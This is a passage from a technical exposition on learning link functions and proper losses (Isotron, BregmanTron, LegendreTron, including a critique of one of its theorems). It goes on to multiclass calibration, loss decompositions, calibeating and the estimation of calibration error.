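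Adam Kalai and Ravi Sastry's Isotron algorithm (2009) was the first method proven to learn both w and u efficiently. In each round, it holds w fixed and sets u to the increasing function of the scores w·x that best fits the outcomes in squared error. It then holds u fixed and moves w to reduce the remaining errors. The proof requires new data for every round, which Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011) call very wasteful in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*.

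Their version, L-Isotron, which later papers call SLIsotron, can use the same data in every round. It requires the slope of u to be at most 1, which keeps the fitted function from following the noise in a few outcomes. Suppose four cases have scores 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and outcomes 0, 1, 0 and 1. The best increasing fit averages the two outcomes that are out of order, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The best fit with slope at most 1 can rise by only 0.1 between consecutive cases, which gives 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6.

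L-Isotron then updates the weights by

w ← w + the average of (yᵢ − u(w·xᵢ))xᵢ over the training cases.

The bracket is the outcome minus the forecast, so this is one step of gradient descent, with step size 1, on the canonical loss whose inverse link is the current u. The algorithm therefore uses a new proper loss in each round, although Kakade and colleagues don't describe it this way. They measure success by squared error, which may not be convex in w even when u is known. The canonical loss for a known u is convex in w, and the limit on the slope of u bounds the loss's curvature, so a step size of 1 is safe when the inputs have length at most 1.

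Kakade and colleagues proved that if the data follow the model, some round produces forecasts close to the true probabilities, and a separate set of data can be used to identify that round. When u is known, the excess squared error shrinks roughly as 1/√m with m training cases, so making the error ten times smaller takes about 100 times as much data. When u is unknown, the guarantee that doesn't depend on the number of inputs shrinks as m^(−1/4), so the same improvement takes about 10,000 times as much data. Another guarantee shrinks as m^(−1/3) but grows with the number of inputs. These are upper limits on the error, so learning u may not always require this much data. If the data don't follow the model, learning it can be as hard as learning parities with noise, a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

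According to Lam and colleagues, the step that fits u does not guarantee that the fitted function stays between 0 and 1. Nock and Menon (2020) introduced the BregmanTron algorithm in *Supervised Learning*. It fits an inverse canonical link instead, so its forecasts are always probabilities. Nock and Menon also proposed reusing a learned loss on a related task, such as a version of the same data with some wrong labels.

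In *All your loss are belong to Bayes*, Christian Walder and Richard Nock estimate a probability distribution over links rather than a single link. They model the probability of class 1 as σ(ν(w·x)), where σ is the two-class softmax and ν is an unknown increasing function. To ensure that ν increases, they write it as a constant plus the integral of f², where f is a random function. They draw f from a Gaussian process, a standard way to put probabilities on smooth functions. Before the model is fitted to data, the average ν is the identity, which corresponds to logistic regression.

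The ISGP-Linkgistic algorithm starts from the weights of ordinary logistic regression. It then alternates between approximating the distribution of ν given the data, with the weights fixed, and improving the weights, with that distribution fixed. Each forecast averages over the approximate distribution of ν, which preserves the order of the scores because an average of increasing functions is increasing.

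The table compares the methods on two-class problems from MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). AUC is the probability that a model scores a random case from class 1 higher than a random case from class 2. Lam and colleagues added the LegendreTron results to the table from *All your loss are belong to Bayes*.

| Method | AUC on MNIST | AUC on Fashion-MNIST |
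|---|---|---|
| LegendreTron | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| ISGP-Linkgistic | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Gaussian process that need not increase | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Logistic regression | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| BregmanTron | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| SLIsotron | 94.6% | 90.7% |

The early link-learning methods did worse than logistic regression, which learns no link. The Gaussian-process method was the first to beat logistic regression, though only on Fashion-MNIST. Requiring ν to increase made almost no difference on that dataset, although Walder and Nock had tuned the unconstrained version on the test data to give it an advantage.

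AUC is a poor measure of a learned link because it depends only on the order of the scores, which an increasing map doesn't change. The differences in the table therefore come from the weights w, which the choice of link affects during training. The table doesn't show whether the learned links improved the probabilities.

Walder and Nock handle more than two classes by training a separate model for each class against all the others. Each model gives a proper forecast for its own yes-or-no question, but the probabilities need not add up to 1. For example, three models could give sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 1.3. Lam and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary softmax regression on three ten-class image collections, and softmax regression was more accurate on all three.

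### LegendreTron

LegendreTron, from Lam and colleagues, is an attempt to learn one canonical link for all the classes together. It computes a forecast in three steps. The first two have weights, which it learns together, and the third is fixed:

1. A linear layer turns the input x into K−1 raw scores, z = Wx + b.
2. A stack of maps transforms the scores. Each map is the gradient of an input-convex neural network.
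3. Softmax, with the reference score fixed at 0, turns the transformed scores into probabilities.

An input-convex network computes a single number that is a convex function of its inputs. Each layer takes a weighted sum of the original inputs, adds the previous layer's outputs multiplied by positive weights, and applies log(1 + exp(t)), which is convex and increasing. An increasing convex function of a convex function is convex, so every layer preserves convexity. Lam and colleagues add a positive multiple of half the squared length of the input to the network's output. This adds a positive multiple of the input to the gradient, which ensures that the gradient map has an inverse.

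For example, suppose the network has one unit and computes g(z) = ½(z₁² + z₂²) + log(1 + exp(z₁ + z₂)). Its gradient adds 1/(1 + exp(−z₁ − z₂)) to both scores. If the linear layer produces (0.6, 0.2), the gradient adds 0.69 to each score, giving (1.29, 0.89). Softmax, with the third score fixed at 0, then gives the forecast (0.514, 0.345, 0.141).

Training minimises the average log loss by gradient descent. If every map in the stack is the identity, LegendreTron reduces to softmax regression, which Lam and colleagues use as the baseline.

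Although the aim is to learn a loss, training minimises the log loss throughout, so the Bayes risk is always Shannon's entropy. The same is true of ISGP-Linkgistic. These methods change only the link, which Reid and colleagues call the parametrisation. A learned link can still improve the forecasts, because it lets a linear model represent probabilities that softmax regression can't. But that gain comes from a more flexible model, not from weighing errors differently.

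### How LegendreTron performed

Lam and colleagues compared LegendreTron with softmax regression on 15 public datasets with 3 to 1,000 classes. They randomly split each dataset into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and repeated this 20 times. In some runs they replaced 20% or 50% of the training labels with random wrong ones. The table gives the average test accuracy for nine of the datasets, with LegendreTron first and softmax regression second.

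| Dataset | Classes | True labels | 20% wrong | 50% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aloi | 1,000 | 88.1 / 10.3 | 83.0 / 7.1 | 75.2 / 3.5 |
| sector | 105 | 89.7 / 8.8 | 81.0 / 4.1 | 57.4 / 3.2 |
| letter | 26 | 79.8 / 53.4 | 74.2 / 51.2 | 64.3 / 46.8 |
| news20 | 20 | 75.7 / 63.1 | 73.5 / 50.5 | 51.7 / 31.5 |
| vowel | 11 | 79.7 / 44.6 | 63.8 / 43.4 | 40.9 / 35.4 |
| usps | 10 | 95.2 / 93.8 | 92.9 / 93.0 | 90.2 / 90.5 |
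| dna | 3 | 92.8 / 94.4 | 82.6 / 89.6 | 58.2 / 64.2 |
| wine | 3 | 96.9 / 97.8 | 91.0 / 96.3 | 69.4 / 77.4 |
| svmguide2 | 3 | 56.0 / 56.0 | 56.0 / 56.0 | 51.7 / 52.4 |

In their conference abstract, Lam and colleagues highlight that LegendreTron won on every dataset with more than ten classes, by a t-test at the 99% level. The test probably overstates the certainty, because the 20 random splits share most of their training cases, so they are not independent. The differences on the datasets with many classes are far too large for this to matter.

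A larger concern is the baseline, softmax regression, which got 10.3% of cases right on aloi and 8.8% on sector. These scores are far better than guessing but very low for a model with 128 inputs on aloi and 55,197 on sector, because a linear model with that many inputs can usually tell most classes apart. Lam and colleagues don't compare the scores with those of other classifiers on the same data, so we can't tell from their results whether softmax regression could do no better or was badly trained.

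The results show signs of poor training. Lam and colleagues trained both methods with the same learning rate, schedule and number of passes through the data. They used the same settings for every dataset except aloi, which got more passes. On svmguide2, both methods had the same average accuracy, 56.01%, whether the labels were all correct or 20% were wrong. This would happen if both models always predicted the most common class, and a well-trained model should do better than that.

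The structure of LegendreTron also suggests that part of the gap of almost 78 percentage points may be a difference in training speed. With the sizes that Lam and colleagues used for aloi, each network's gradient equals a positive multiple of its input plus a combination of nine fixed vectors. The two networks together therefore multiply the 999 scores by a single number and then shift them within a space of at most 18 dimensions. The shifts can add something that a linear model lacks. The linear layer could do the multiplication alone, but the separate multiplication may speed up training by letting all the scores grow at once. A carefully tuned softmax regression on the same splits would show how much of the gap comes from training speed.

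Lam and colleagues suggest that the learned map may offer some tolerance to wrong labels, but the results are mixed. On aloi and letter, LegendreTron kept a large lead. On vowel, its lead fell from 35 points with true labels to about 6 with half of them wrong. On dna, it did significantly worse at every noise level, and its deficit was larger with wrong labels than without them. With half the labels wrong, softmax regression had the higher average on six of the 15 datasets, and five of those six had at most six classes. This may be because a flexible model has more capacity to fit wrong labels.

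Lam and colleagues also replaced the linear layer with a small convolutional network. With this network, the learned link raised accuracy from 99.40% to 99.59% on MNIST, from 92.80% to 92.88% on Fashion-MNIST and from 98.12% to 98.26% on Kuzushiji-MNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters. These gains are small and are reported without margins of error.

All of these tables report accuracy or AUC, but none reports calibration or average log loss on test data. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so a model can gain accuracy while its probabilities get worse. The omission is odd because the method is designed to learn the map from scores to probabilities.

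### Does the stack give a canonical link?

LegendreTron relies on Theorem 4.3 of Lam and colleagues, which states that if two maps have symmetric, positive definite derivative matrices everywhere, applying one after the other gives the gradient of a strictly convex function. They apply it to the networks and softmax, and conclude that the whole map from z to q is an inverse canonical link.

The theorem is false for three or more classes, and the map that doubles the score for sun is a counterexample. That map is the gradient of v₁² + ½v₂², and softmax is the gradient of log(1 + exp(v₁) + exp(v₂)). Both functions are strictly convex, but the derivative matrix of the composed map has −0.15 and −0.30 off the diagonal, so it isn't symmetric. By the chain rule, the derivative matrix of a composition is the product of two matrices, and a product of two symmetric matrices is symmetric only if the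 order of multiplication doesn't matter. With two classes the matrices are single numbers, so the order never matters and the theorem holds.

The failure also occurs with LegendreTron's own networks. In the example with one unit, at the scores (0.6, 0.2), the probability of sun changes with the score for cloud at a rate of −0.162, while the probability of cloud changes with the score for sun at a rate of −0.167. The two rates are close, but symmetry requires them to be equal, and nothing in deeper or wider networks enforces this.

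The proof correctly shows that the product of the two matrices has positive eigenvalues. It then applies a theorem about the eigenvalues of matrix sums to the product and its transpose, and concludes that the product is positive definite. That theorem requires every real linear combination of the two matrices to have real eigenvalues. The difference between a matrix and its transpose has imaginary eigenvalues unless the matrix is symmetric, so the condition holds only if the product is already symmetric.

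The product need not be positive definite. For example, at the forecast (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), the map that doubles the score for sun has a matrix M with rows (0.500, −0.240) and (−0.480, 0.250). For x = (0.7, 1), x·Mx is about −0.009.

The appendix to the same paper correctly states that the composition of two gradients of convex functions need not be the gradient of a convex function. The later extended version still includes the theorem, and there appears to be no published correction.

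Much of LegendreTron still holds without the theorem. Each network's gradient maps the space of scores one-to-one onto itself, and softmax maps that space one-to-one onto the interior of the simplex, so their composition is a valid inverse link. Training minimises the log loss, which is strictly proper, so the expected loss for a single input is still lowest at the true probabilities. The reported accuracies don't depend on the theorem either.

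For more than two classes, however, the link is in general not canonical for any proper loss, so there is no learned proper loss to recover or reuse on another task. The gradient of the training loss in z is not the forecast minus the outcome, and the loss need not be convex in z. With two classes, the learned link is the canonical link of some proper loss, but training still minimises the log loss instead of that one. Lam and colleagues also use the same theorem to argue that their networks can approximate every inverse canonical link.

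### Constructions that do give canonical links

One remedy, used in *Input Convex Gradient Networks* (2021), is to start with a map whose derivative matrix is M and find a second map whose derivative matrix, at the first map's output, is the transpose of M. Applying the second map after the first gives a map with derivative matrix MᵀM, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. For example, the first map can multiply the inputs by a matrix A and then apply an increasing function σ to each entry. The second map then applies a function γ, whose slope at σ(t) is σ′(t), to each entry and multiplies the result by Aᵀ.

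This construction gives the gradient of a convex function, but the result may not be a forecast. For instance, we can repair the map that doubles the score for sun by also doubling its first output. At the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the matrix then has rows (1.00, −0.30) and (−0.30, 0.21), which is symmetric. But the outputs for sun and cloud are 1.0 and 0.3, which add up to more than 1. For a canonical link, the outputs must also stay inside the simplex.

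Averaging satisfies both requirements, because an average of symmetric, positive definite matrices is symmetric and positive definite, and an average of forecasts is a forecast. We can take several copies of softmax, each with its own positive scale β and constants added to the scores, and average their forecasts with positive weights. The result is an inverse canonical link for any number of classes. For example, the scores (0.916, 0.405) give (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with β = 1 and about (0.658, 0.237, 0.105) with β = 2, so equal weights give (0.579, 0.268, 0.153).

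The conjugate G* is the same weighted average of the copies' conjugates, each of which is log(1 + Σ exp(βvᵢ + bᵢ))/β, where the bᵢ are the added constants. The canonical loss is G*(v) − vᵢ. Training could learn the weights, scales and constants, and every setting would correspond to a strictly proper loss. But if training minimised the canonical loss, it could lower the loss by shrinking all the penalties instead of improving the forecasts. A fair comparison between settings therefore needs a fixed proper loss, such as the log loss.

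A designer can also learn the generator as a function of the probabilities. Any smooth convex function of the probabilities with bounded slopes, including the output of an input-convex network, can be added to the generator of the log loss. The sum is strictly convex and still infinitely steep at the boundary, so its canonical link maps some forecast to every list of scores. Computing a forecast from the scores, however, requires solving a convex problem in K−1 variables for each input. The learned map in LegendreTron avoids this step because it goes directly from scores to probabilities.

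### Choosing the generator for a task

If we know what the forecasts will be used for, we can derive the generator from that purpose instead of fitting it to data. Plaud and colleagues do this for their loss for estimating the effect of a treatment, which appeared earlier as an example of a canonical link. The link is canonical because it comes from the generator.

The estimate weights each person by 1/q, where q is the predicted probability of the treatment they received. An error of 0.03 in q therefore does far more harm when the true probability is near zero. If the true probability is 0.05 and the forecast is 0.02, the person gets a weight of 50 instead of 20. If the true probability is 0.45 and the forecast is 0.42, the weight is about 2.4 instead of 2.2.

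Plaud and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the final estimate is at most a constant plus a multiple of the average of d(p, q), which measures the harm from forecasting q when the true probability is p. The harm is zero when q = p, and near that point it grows in proportion to the squared error in q, at a rate given by its curvature at p. For a proper loss, the corresponding curvature is the weight function, so setting the two curvatures equal determines the loss. With two classes, such a loss always exists because any positive function can serve as a weight.

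A model needs the inverse of the link, which maps scores to probabilities. For this loss, computing the inverse means finding the largest root of a fourth-degree equation, which can be done with a formula. The link spreads extreme probabilities over a much wider range of scores than softmax does. A forecast of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −10,200, compared with −4.6 under softmax.

Pairing the tailored loss with softmax instead would make training unstable. If a treated person has a forecast of 0.01, the gradient with respect to the score is about −19,800 with softmax and −0.99 with the canonical link. The gradient is so large with softmax because the loss's weight function is too large to balance the slope of softmax, whereas the Brier score's gradients vanish with softmax because its weight function is too small near 0 and 1.

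Plaud and colleagues tested the loss on data from a 2017 causal inference competition, which combines real characteristics of 4,802 people with simulated treatments and outcomes, so the true effect is known. They used 32 simulated settings and three ways of estimating the effect, giving 96 comparisons for each type of model. Replacing the log loss and softmax with the tailored loss and its canonical link reduced the error in 95 of the 96 comparisons for a neural network and in 62 for gradient-boosted decision trees. The gains were larger in settings where more of the true probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as expected from the theory.

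The loss matches the harm near the true probability, but the two can differ farther away, where Plaud and colleagues have no guarantee that the loss is the best choice. Training also takes somewhat longer than with the log loss. For other tasks, the link's inverse may have no closed form, so a computer has to search numerically for each forecast.

The tailored loss also falls towards minus infinity as a treated person's forecast approaches 1, reaching about −208 at a forecast of 0.99, while the log loss never goes below zero. This is harmless for the expected loss if nobody's true probability is 0 or 1, as Plaud and colleagues assume. But a model flexible enough to separate the treated from the untreated in its training data can lower its average training loss indefinitely.

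Plaud and colleagues treat only two classes and remark that the definitions extend easily to more. Matching the curvature is harder to extend, because with three or more classes a designer can't choose the second derivatives freely. For instance, the matrix with rows (1 + q₂, 0) and (0, 1) is symmetric and positive definite everywhere, but it isn't the matrix of second derivatives of any generator. Its top-left entry changes with q₂, so its off-diagonal entry would have to change with q₁, but that entry is always 0.

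The treatment problem passes this test if the harm is a sum of one term for each treatment, as it is with two. The generator is then the sum of 1/qᵢ − 2 log qᵢ over the treatments, and with one score per treatment the forecast is

qᵢ = 1/(√(1 + λ − vᵢ) − 1),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. A computer can find λ by repeatedly halving an interval, as it does for entmax, so a study with ten treatments would need the same one-dimensional search as a study with three.

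## What calibration means for several classes

The experiments on learned links measured accuracy, not calibration. With three or more classes, there are several ways to check calibration, and a model can pass some of them even though all its forecasts are wrong.

### Full, class-wise and top-class calibration

For each forecast vector q that a model makes, let r be the vector of class frequencies among the cases that receive q. The model has full calibration if r = q for every such q. For example, if a model forecasts probabilities of 0.5 for sunny, 0.3 for cloudy and 0.2 for rainy, then half of all days with that forecast must be sunny, 30% cloudy and 20% rainy.

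Class-wise calibration considers one class at a time. Among the cases where the forecast for rain is 0.2, whatever the other two probabilities are, it must rain 20% of the time. The same must hold for every class and every probability. Top-class calibration considers only the highest probability in each forecast. Among the cases where that probability is 0.7, the top class must occur 70% of the time.

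*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists "joint", "strong" and "canonical" as other names for full calibration. Canonical calibration is unrelated to the canonical link. A model can be fully calibrated or badly calibrated whether or not it uses a canonical link.

Full calibration implies both weaker kinds, because averaging correct vectors gives correct averages, but a model can have both weaker kinds without being fully calibrated. For example, suppose a model makes the six forecasts in the table equally often.

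| Forecast | Actual frequencies | Frequency of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.4 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) | 0.5 |

The forecasts are the permutations of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In the first three rows, which hold the even permutations, the first class occurs 0.1 more often than forecast and the second 0.1 less often. In the other three rows the errors are reversed. For example, the first class has a forecast probability of 0.5 in two rows, where it occurs with frequencies 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. The errors cancel in the same way for every class and every probability, so the model has class-wise calibration. The top probability is always 0.5 and the top class occurs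 half the time, so the model also has top-class calibration, even though all six forecast vectors are wrong.

Class-wise calibration does not imply top-class calibration, although Lane describes it as the more restrictive of the two. Suppose a model makes the forecasts (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) equally often, and the actual frequencies are (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). For each class, the average actual frequency matches the forecast at every probability the model gives that class. But the top probability is 0.4 only for the first forecast, and its top class occurs half the time, so the model is not top-class calibrated. With two classes, class-wise and full calibration are the same.

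### Splitting the loss

The expected loss of any forecaster splits into a part due to miscalibration and a part that remains once the forecasts are corrected. Among the cases with forecast q, the classes occur with frequencies r, so the expected loss is L(r, q). The Bregman divergence D(r, q) is the excess of this loss over the lowest attainable one, L(r, r) = −G(r). So

L(r, q) = D(r, q) − G(r).

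Averaging over all the forecasts that the model makes gives

expected loss = average of D(r, q) + average of −G(r).

The first term is the calibration error and the second is the refinement. The calibration error is never negative, and for a strictly proper loss it is zero only if the model is fully calibrated. The refinement depends on how the forecasts group the cases, but not on the probabilities forecast for each group.

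The decomposition of the Brier score goes back to Frederick Sanders (1963) and Allan Murphy (1973). In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) proved the decomposition for any strictly proper loss and any finite number of classes. Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg had published the two-class version in the early 1980s. Machine-learning papers also often cite a 2015 article by Meelis Kull and Peter Flach.

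Bröcker splits the refinement further, writing it as the uncertainty minus the resolution. The uncertainty is the expected loss of a forecast that always gives the overall class frequencies, and this forecast is fully calibrated. The resolution is the average divergence of the group frequencies r from the overall frequencies.

In the six-forecast example, each forecast is off by 0.1 in two classes, so the Brier calibration error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Adding the refinement of 0.60 gives the expected score of 0.62. Each class occurs a third of the time overall, so the uncertainty is 0.667 and the resolution is 0.067.

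### Calibrated forecasts can waste information

Suppose a model gives the forecast (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to two equally large groups of days. The true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) in one group and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) in the other. Their average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the model is fully calibrated. Its expected Brier score is 0.62. A model that forecast each group's true probabilities would score 0.46 on the first and 0.66 on the second, or 0.56 on average. It would also predict the right class on 55% of days instead of 50%.

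The difference of 0.06 is the grouping loss, the cost of giving the same forecast to cases with different probabilities. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, derive the full split for any proper loss. If p is the vector of true probabilities given the model's input, the expected loss is

average of D(r, q) + average of D(p, r) + average of −G(p).

The terms are the calibration error (0 in the example), the grouping loss (0.06) and the uncertainty that remains even for someone who uses the input perfectly (0.56). The last term is irreducible only relative to the input. If the model also received satellite images, some of the 0.56 would become grouping loss for any forecaster who ignored them.

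A correction that uses only the forecast q can remove the calibration error but not the grouping loss, because it can't separate cases with the same q. A calibration check can't detect grouping loss either. Lane describes a diagram that can detect it, which divides cases with similar forecasts into two regions of the input space, chosen to make their accuracies as different as possible, and plots both accuracies. *Beyond calibration* (2022) contains such diagrams for vision networks, along with constructed classifiers that are accurate and calibrated but have a high grouping loss.

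### Lower loss, worse calibration

Since the loss is a sum, one model can have a lower loss than another and still be worse calibrated. The table compares three forecasters in the six-forecast example.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The six forecasts as made | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) every time | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| The actual frequencies in each row | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

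The uniform forecast is better calibrated than the original model but has a worse Brier score. Bröcker points out that when forecasters are miscalibrated, a better informed one can score worse than a less informed one, because poor calibration can outweigh the extra information.

This happens in practice when people average models. Suppose an event depends on two independent signals, each equally likely to be on or off. The event is certain if both are on, impossible if both are off, and has probability 0.5 otherwise. Each of two forecasters sees a different signal and correctly forecasts 0.75 if it is on and 0.25 if it is off. When both signals are on, their average forecast is 0.75, although the event is certain. Averaging lowers the Brier score from 0.375 to 0.3125 but raises the calibration error from 0 to 0.0625. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that, in general, averaging calibrated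 models need not preserve calibration.

The opposite mistake is to judge models by calibration error alone. In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) re-examined a published comparison of ways to correct image classifiers after training. The method with the lowest calibration error rounds each class's probability into bins and doesn't rescale the results to sum to 1. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it cut the class-wise calibration error from 0.0006 to 0.0001 on average, but the Brier score, averaged over classes, rose from 0.008 to 0.018. Accuracy fell from 95% to 89%, and on the 100-class version of the task from 78% to 48%. The method's class-wise calibration error was low, but its calibration error was large when Resin measured deviations from full calibration.

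### What calibration gives a decision maker

Suppose a user replaces each forecast q with a new forecast g(q). All cases with the same q get the same new forecast, so the expected loss becomes the old refinement plus the average of D(r, g(q)). If the model is fully calibrated, then r = q, and no remapping lowers any expected proper loss. Otherwise, replacing each q with r is the best remapping for every proper loss, and it lowers each expected loss by the calibration error for that loss.

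Every decision problem gives a proper loss, so the result also covers decisions. A user who takes fully calibrated forecasts at face value can't do better by reinterpreting them. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) defines a user's regret as the extra payoff that the best rule from forecasts to actions would have earned, compared with taking the forecasts at face value. It proves that this regret equals the calibration error under the loss that the decision problem induces, so calibration is equivalent to zero regret for every user with bounded payoffs.

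Class-wise and top-class calibration don't offer this protection. The six forecasts satisfy both perfectly, but trusting them can still lead to bad decisions. Consider a bet that pays 1 if tomorrow is sunny, loses 1 if it is cloudy, pays nothing if it rains, and costs 0.15 to place. A user who trusts the forecasts bets on (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which gains 0.25 on average, and on (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), which loses 0.05. The user turns down the bet at (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), where it would gain 0.15. Averaged over all six forecasts, this user earns 0.033, while someone who knows the actual frequencies earns 0.067.

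Foster and Hart also show that if no two of a proper loss's penalty lists are more than M apart, the loss's calibration error is at most M times the square root of the Brier calibration error. The proof uses the fact that D(r, q) is then at most M times the distance between r and q. For the bet, M is about 1.44, so the bound is 0.20, well above the actual regret of 0.033. The log loss has no such bound, because its penalties are unlimited.

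Fully calibrated forecasts aren't necessarily the best possible forecasts. In the example with two groups of days, the organiser of the garden party sees (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) every time, chooses the garden and pays 2.6 on average, as the forecast implies. With a separate forecast for each group, the organiser would hire the marquee for the second group, and the average cost would fall to 2.35.

### Calibration for a particular payoff

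Users who know their payoffs may need less than full calibration. *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2025) proposes an alternative called utility calibration. The user computes the payoff that each forecast implies. For each interval of implied payoffs, the method takes the average gap between implied and actual payoffs among the cases in that interval and multiplies it by the share of all cases that fall there. The utility calibration error is the largest such product over all intervals.

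For the bet before the fee, the forecasts (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) imply average payoffs of 0.1 and 0.2, but the actual averages are 0.3 and 0.4. Both implied payoffs are 0.2 too low, and the two forecasts together make up a third of the cases, so the error is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. The error is zero for a user who is paid 1 whenever the top class occurs.

Hegazy and colleagues prove that if a user acts whenever the implied payoff exceeds a threshold, no order-preserving adjustment of the implied payoffs can raise the average gain by more than twice the utility calibration error. Here that limit is 0.133. The best such adjustment makes the user also accept the bet at (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which raises the gain by 0.025. The guarantee concerns how far the user can trust the implied payoff, and it doesn't ensure that the action is the best one available.

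The main advantage is easier measurement, because the estimation error for one fixed payoff shrinks as 1/√n with n test cases, regardless of the number of classes. Finding the worst of all possible payoffs is still computationally intractable, so Hegazy and colleagues draw 1,500 payoffs at random and report the distribution of the resulting errors.

In one experiment, a vision model was tested on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, before and after each of five corrections. For payoffs based on single classes or on the top few classes, the worst error was 0.124 before correction and between 0.022 and 0.054 afterwards. Two of the corrections slightly raised the Brier score, from 0.225 to 0.227 and 0.228, although they cut the payoff error by more than half. One of them was the best of the five for payoffs based on the rank of the true class and the worst for payoffs that assign a fixed value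 to each class. A user therefore learns more from testing the methods on the payoff that matters than from a general ranking.

### Beating a forecaster by its calibration error

Calibration alone is not evidence of skill. Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who may randomise can guarantee long-run calibration for any sequence of outcomes, without knowing anything about them. Foster and Hart therefore set a harder goal in 2023, called calibeating. A second forecaster sees each of a reference forecaster's forecasts before announcing their own, and must achieve a loss no higher than the reference's refinement. The second forecaster then beats the reference by at least the reference's calibration error, while keeping the information in its forecasts.

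A simple method works for the Brier score. When the reference forecasts 0.7, the second forecaster announces how often the event has happened the previous times the reference forecast 0.7. Foster and Hart's *Proper Calibeating* shows that this method works simultaneously for every proper loss whose penalties change at a limited rate. If the penalty list never moves further than the forecast does, the average loss after t rounds exceeds the target by at most 2B(ln t + 1)/t, where B is the number of distinct forecasts the reference uses. With 10 distinct forecasts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 0.02.

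The method can fail when the loss is discontinuous. Suppose the reference always gives the same forecast, the outcomes alternate between 0 and 1, and the loss is the 0-1 loss, with ties going to 1. The running average is exactly one half before every 0 and below one half before every 1, so the method predicts the wrong class every time. Its loss is 1 per round, while the target is at most one half.

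A forecaster who beats another under one proper loss may lose under a different one. In an example from Foster and Hart, an event happens in five of ten rounds. The reference forecaster announces 0.2 five times and 0.8 five times. A rival announces 0.5 six times, and 0 and 1 twice each. Both are perfectly calibrated. The rival has the lower Brier score, 0.30 against 0.32, but the reference has the lower spherical loss, 0.1754 against 0.1757. Calibration under the Brier score implies calibration under every bounded proper loss, but better refinement under the Brier score doesn't imply better refinement under other losses, because they weight the same information differently. Foster and Hart therefore require the rival to be calibrated within every combination of the two forecasts. The rival here fails because the event never happened when the reference announced 0.2 and the rival announced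 0.5. A forecaster who passes beats the reference under every bounded proper loss, and a user who has this forecast gains nothing by also looking at the reference's.

*Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) reduces the problem to the standard one of online learning with low regret, and proves that the two are equally hard. Over T rounds, the total excess grows in proportion to log T for mixable losses and to √T for bounded proper losses in general. Fichtl, Guzmán and Mehta (2026), in *Calibeating for General Proper Losses*, found the same reduction independently. Their algorithm handles the log loss, the Brier score and all the Tsallis losses between them at once. In each round it chooses the forecast that minimises the total loss on past outcomes plus a regularising term. The part of the excess that grows with T is of order K^(2−α) log T, so it depends on the number of classes K for the log loss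 (α = 1) but not for the Brier score (α = 2).

### Why full calibration is hard to measure

These results assume that the frequencies r are known or can be observed over many repeated forecasts. A modern classifier almost never gives the same vector twice, so a test set contains one outcome per forecast. From such data alone, nobody can distinguish a calibrated model from one where each vector always leads to the same class. Hegazy and colleagues cite proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can estimate the average distance between q and r, even with two classes. Estimation is possible if r changes smoothly with q, but the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of classes.

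The usual way to measure calibration is to group similar forecasts into bins. Ten bins may be enough for a single probability, but the number of possible forecast vectors with entries in multiples of 0.1 is 66 for three classes, 92,378 for ten and more than 40 trillion for a hundred. Most studies therefore report only top-class or class-wise errors.

Binning can also make the estimated calibration error too high or too low. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten cases a top probability of 0.7, the fraction it gets right will differ from 0.7 by 0.11 on average, by chance alone. Errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel, which lowers the estimate. Hegazy and colleagues cite a proof that for any choice of bins there is a model for which the binned estimate of top-class calibration error is off by at least 0.49, when the error itself can't exceed 1.

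Kernel estimators replace bins with weighted averages. They estimate r for each case from the outcomes of the other cases, giving more weight to those with similar forecasts. The bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall with the distance between forecasts. If it is too small, each estimate depends on the outcomes of only a few neighbours, and their randomness looks like miscalibration. Zhou, Popordanoska and Blaschko (2026), in *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration*, use the split of the loss into calibration error and refinement to choose the bandwidth. Noise in the estimate of r raises the estimated calibration error and lowers the estimated refinement by the same amount, so it cancels in their sum. The sum should equal the observed loss, which needs no estimation, so they choose the bandwidth that brings the two closest together. In their experiments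 this gave better estimates than the standard choice, which maximises the likelihood of the forecasts.

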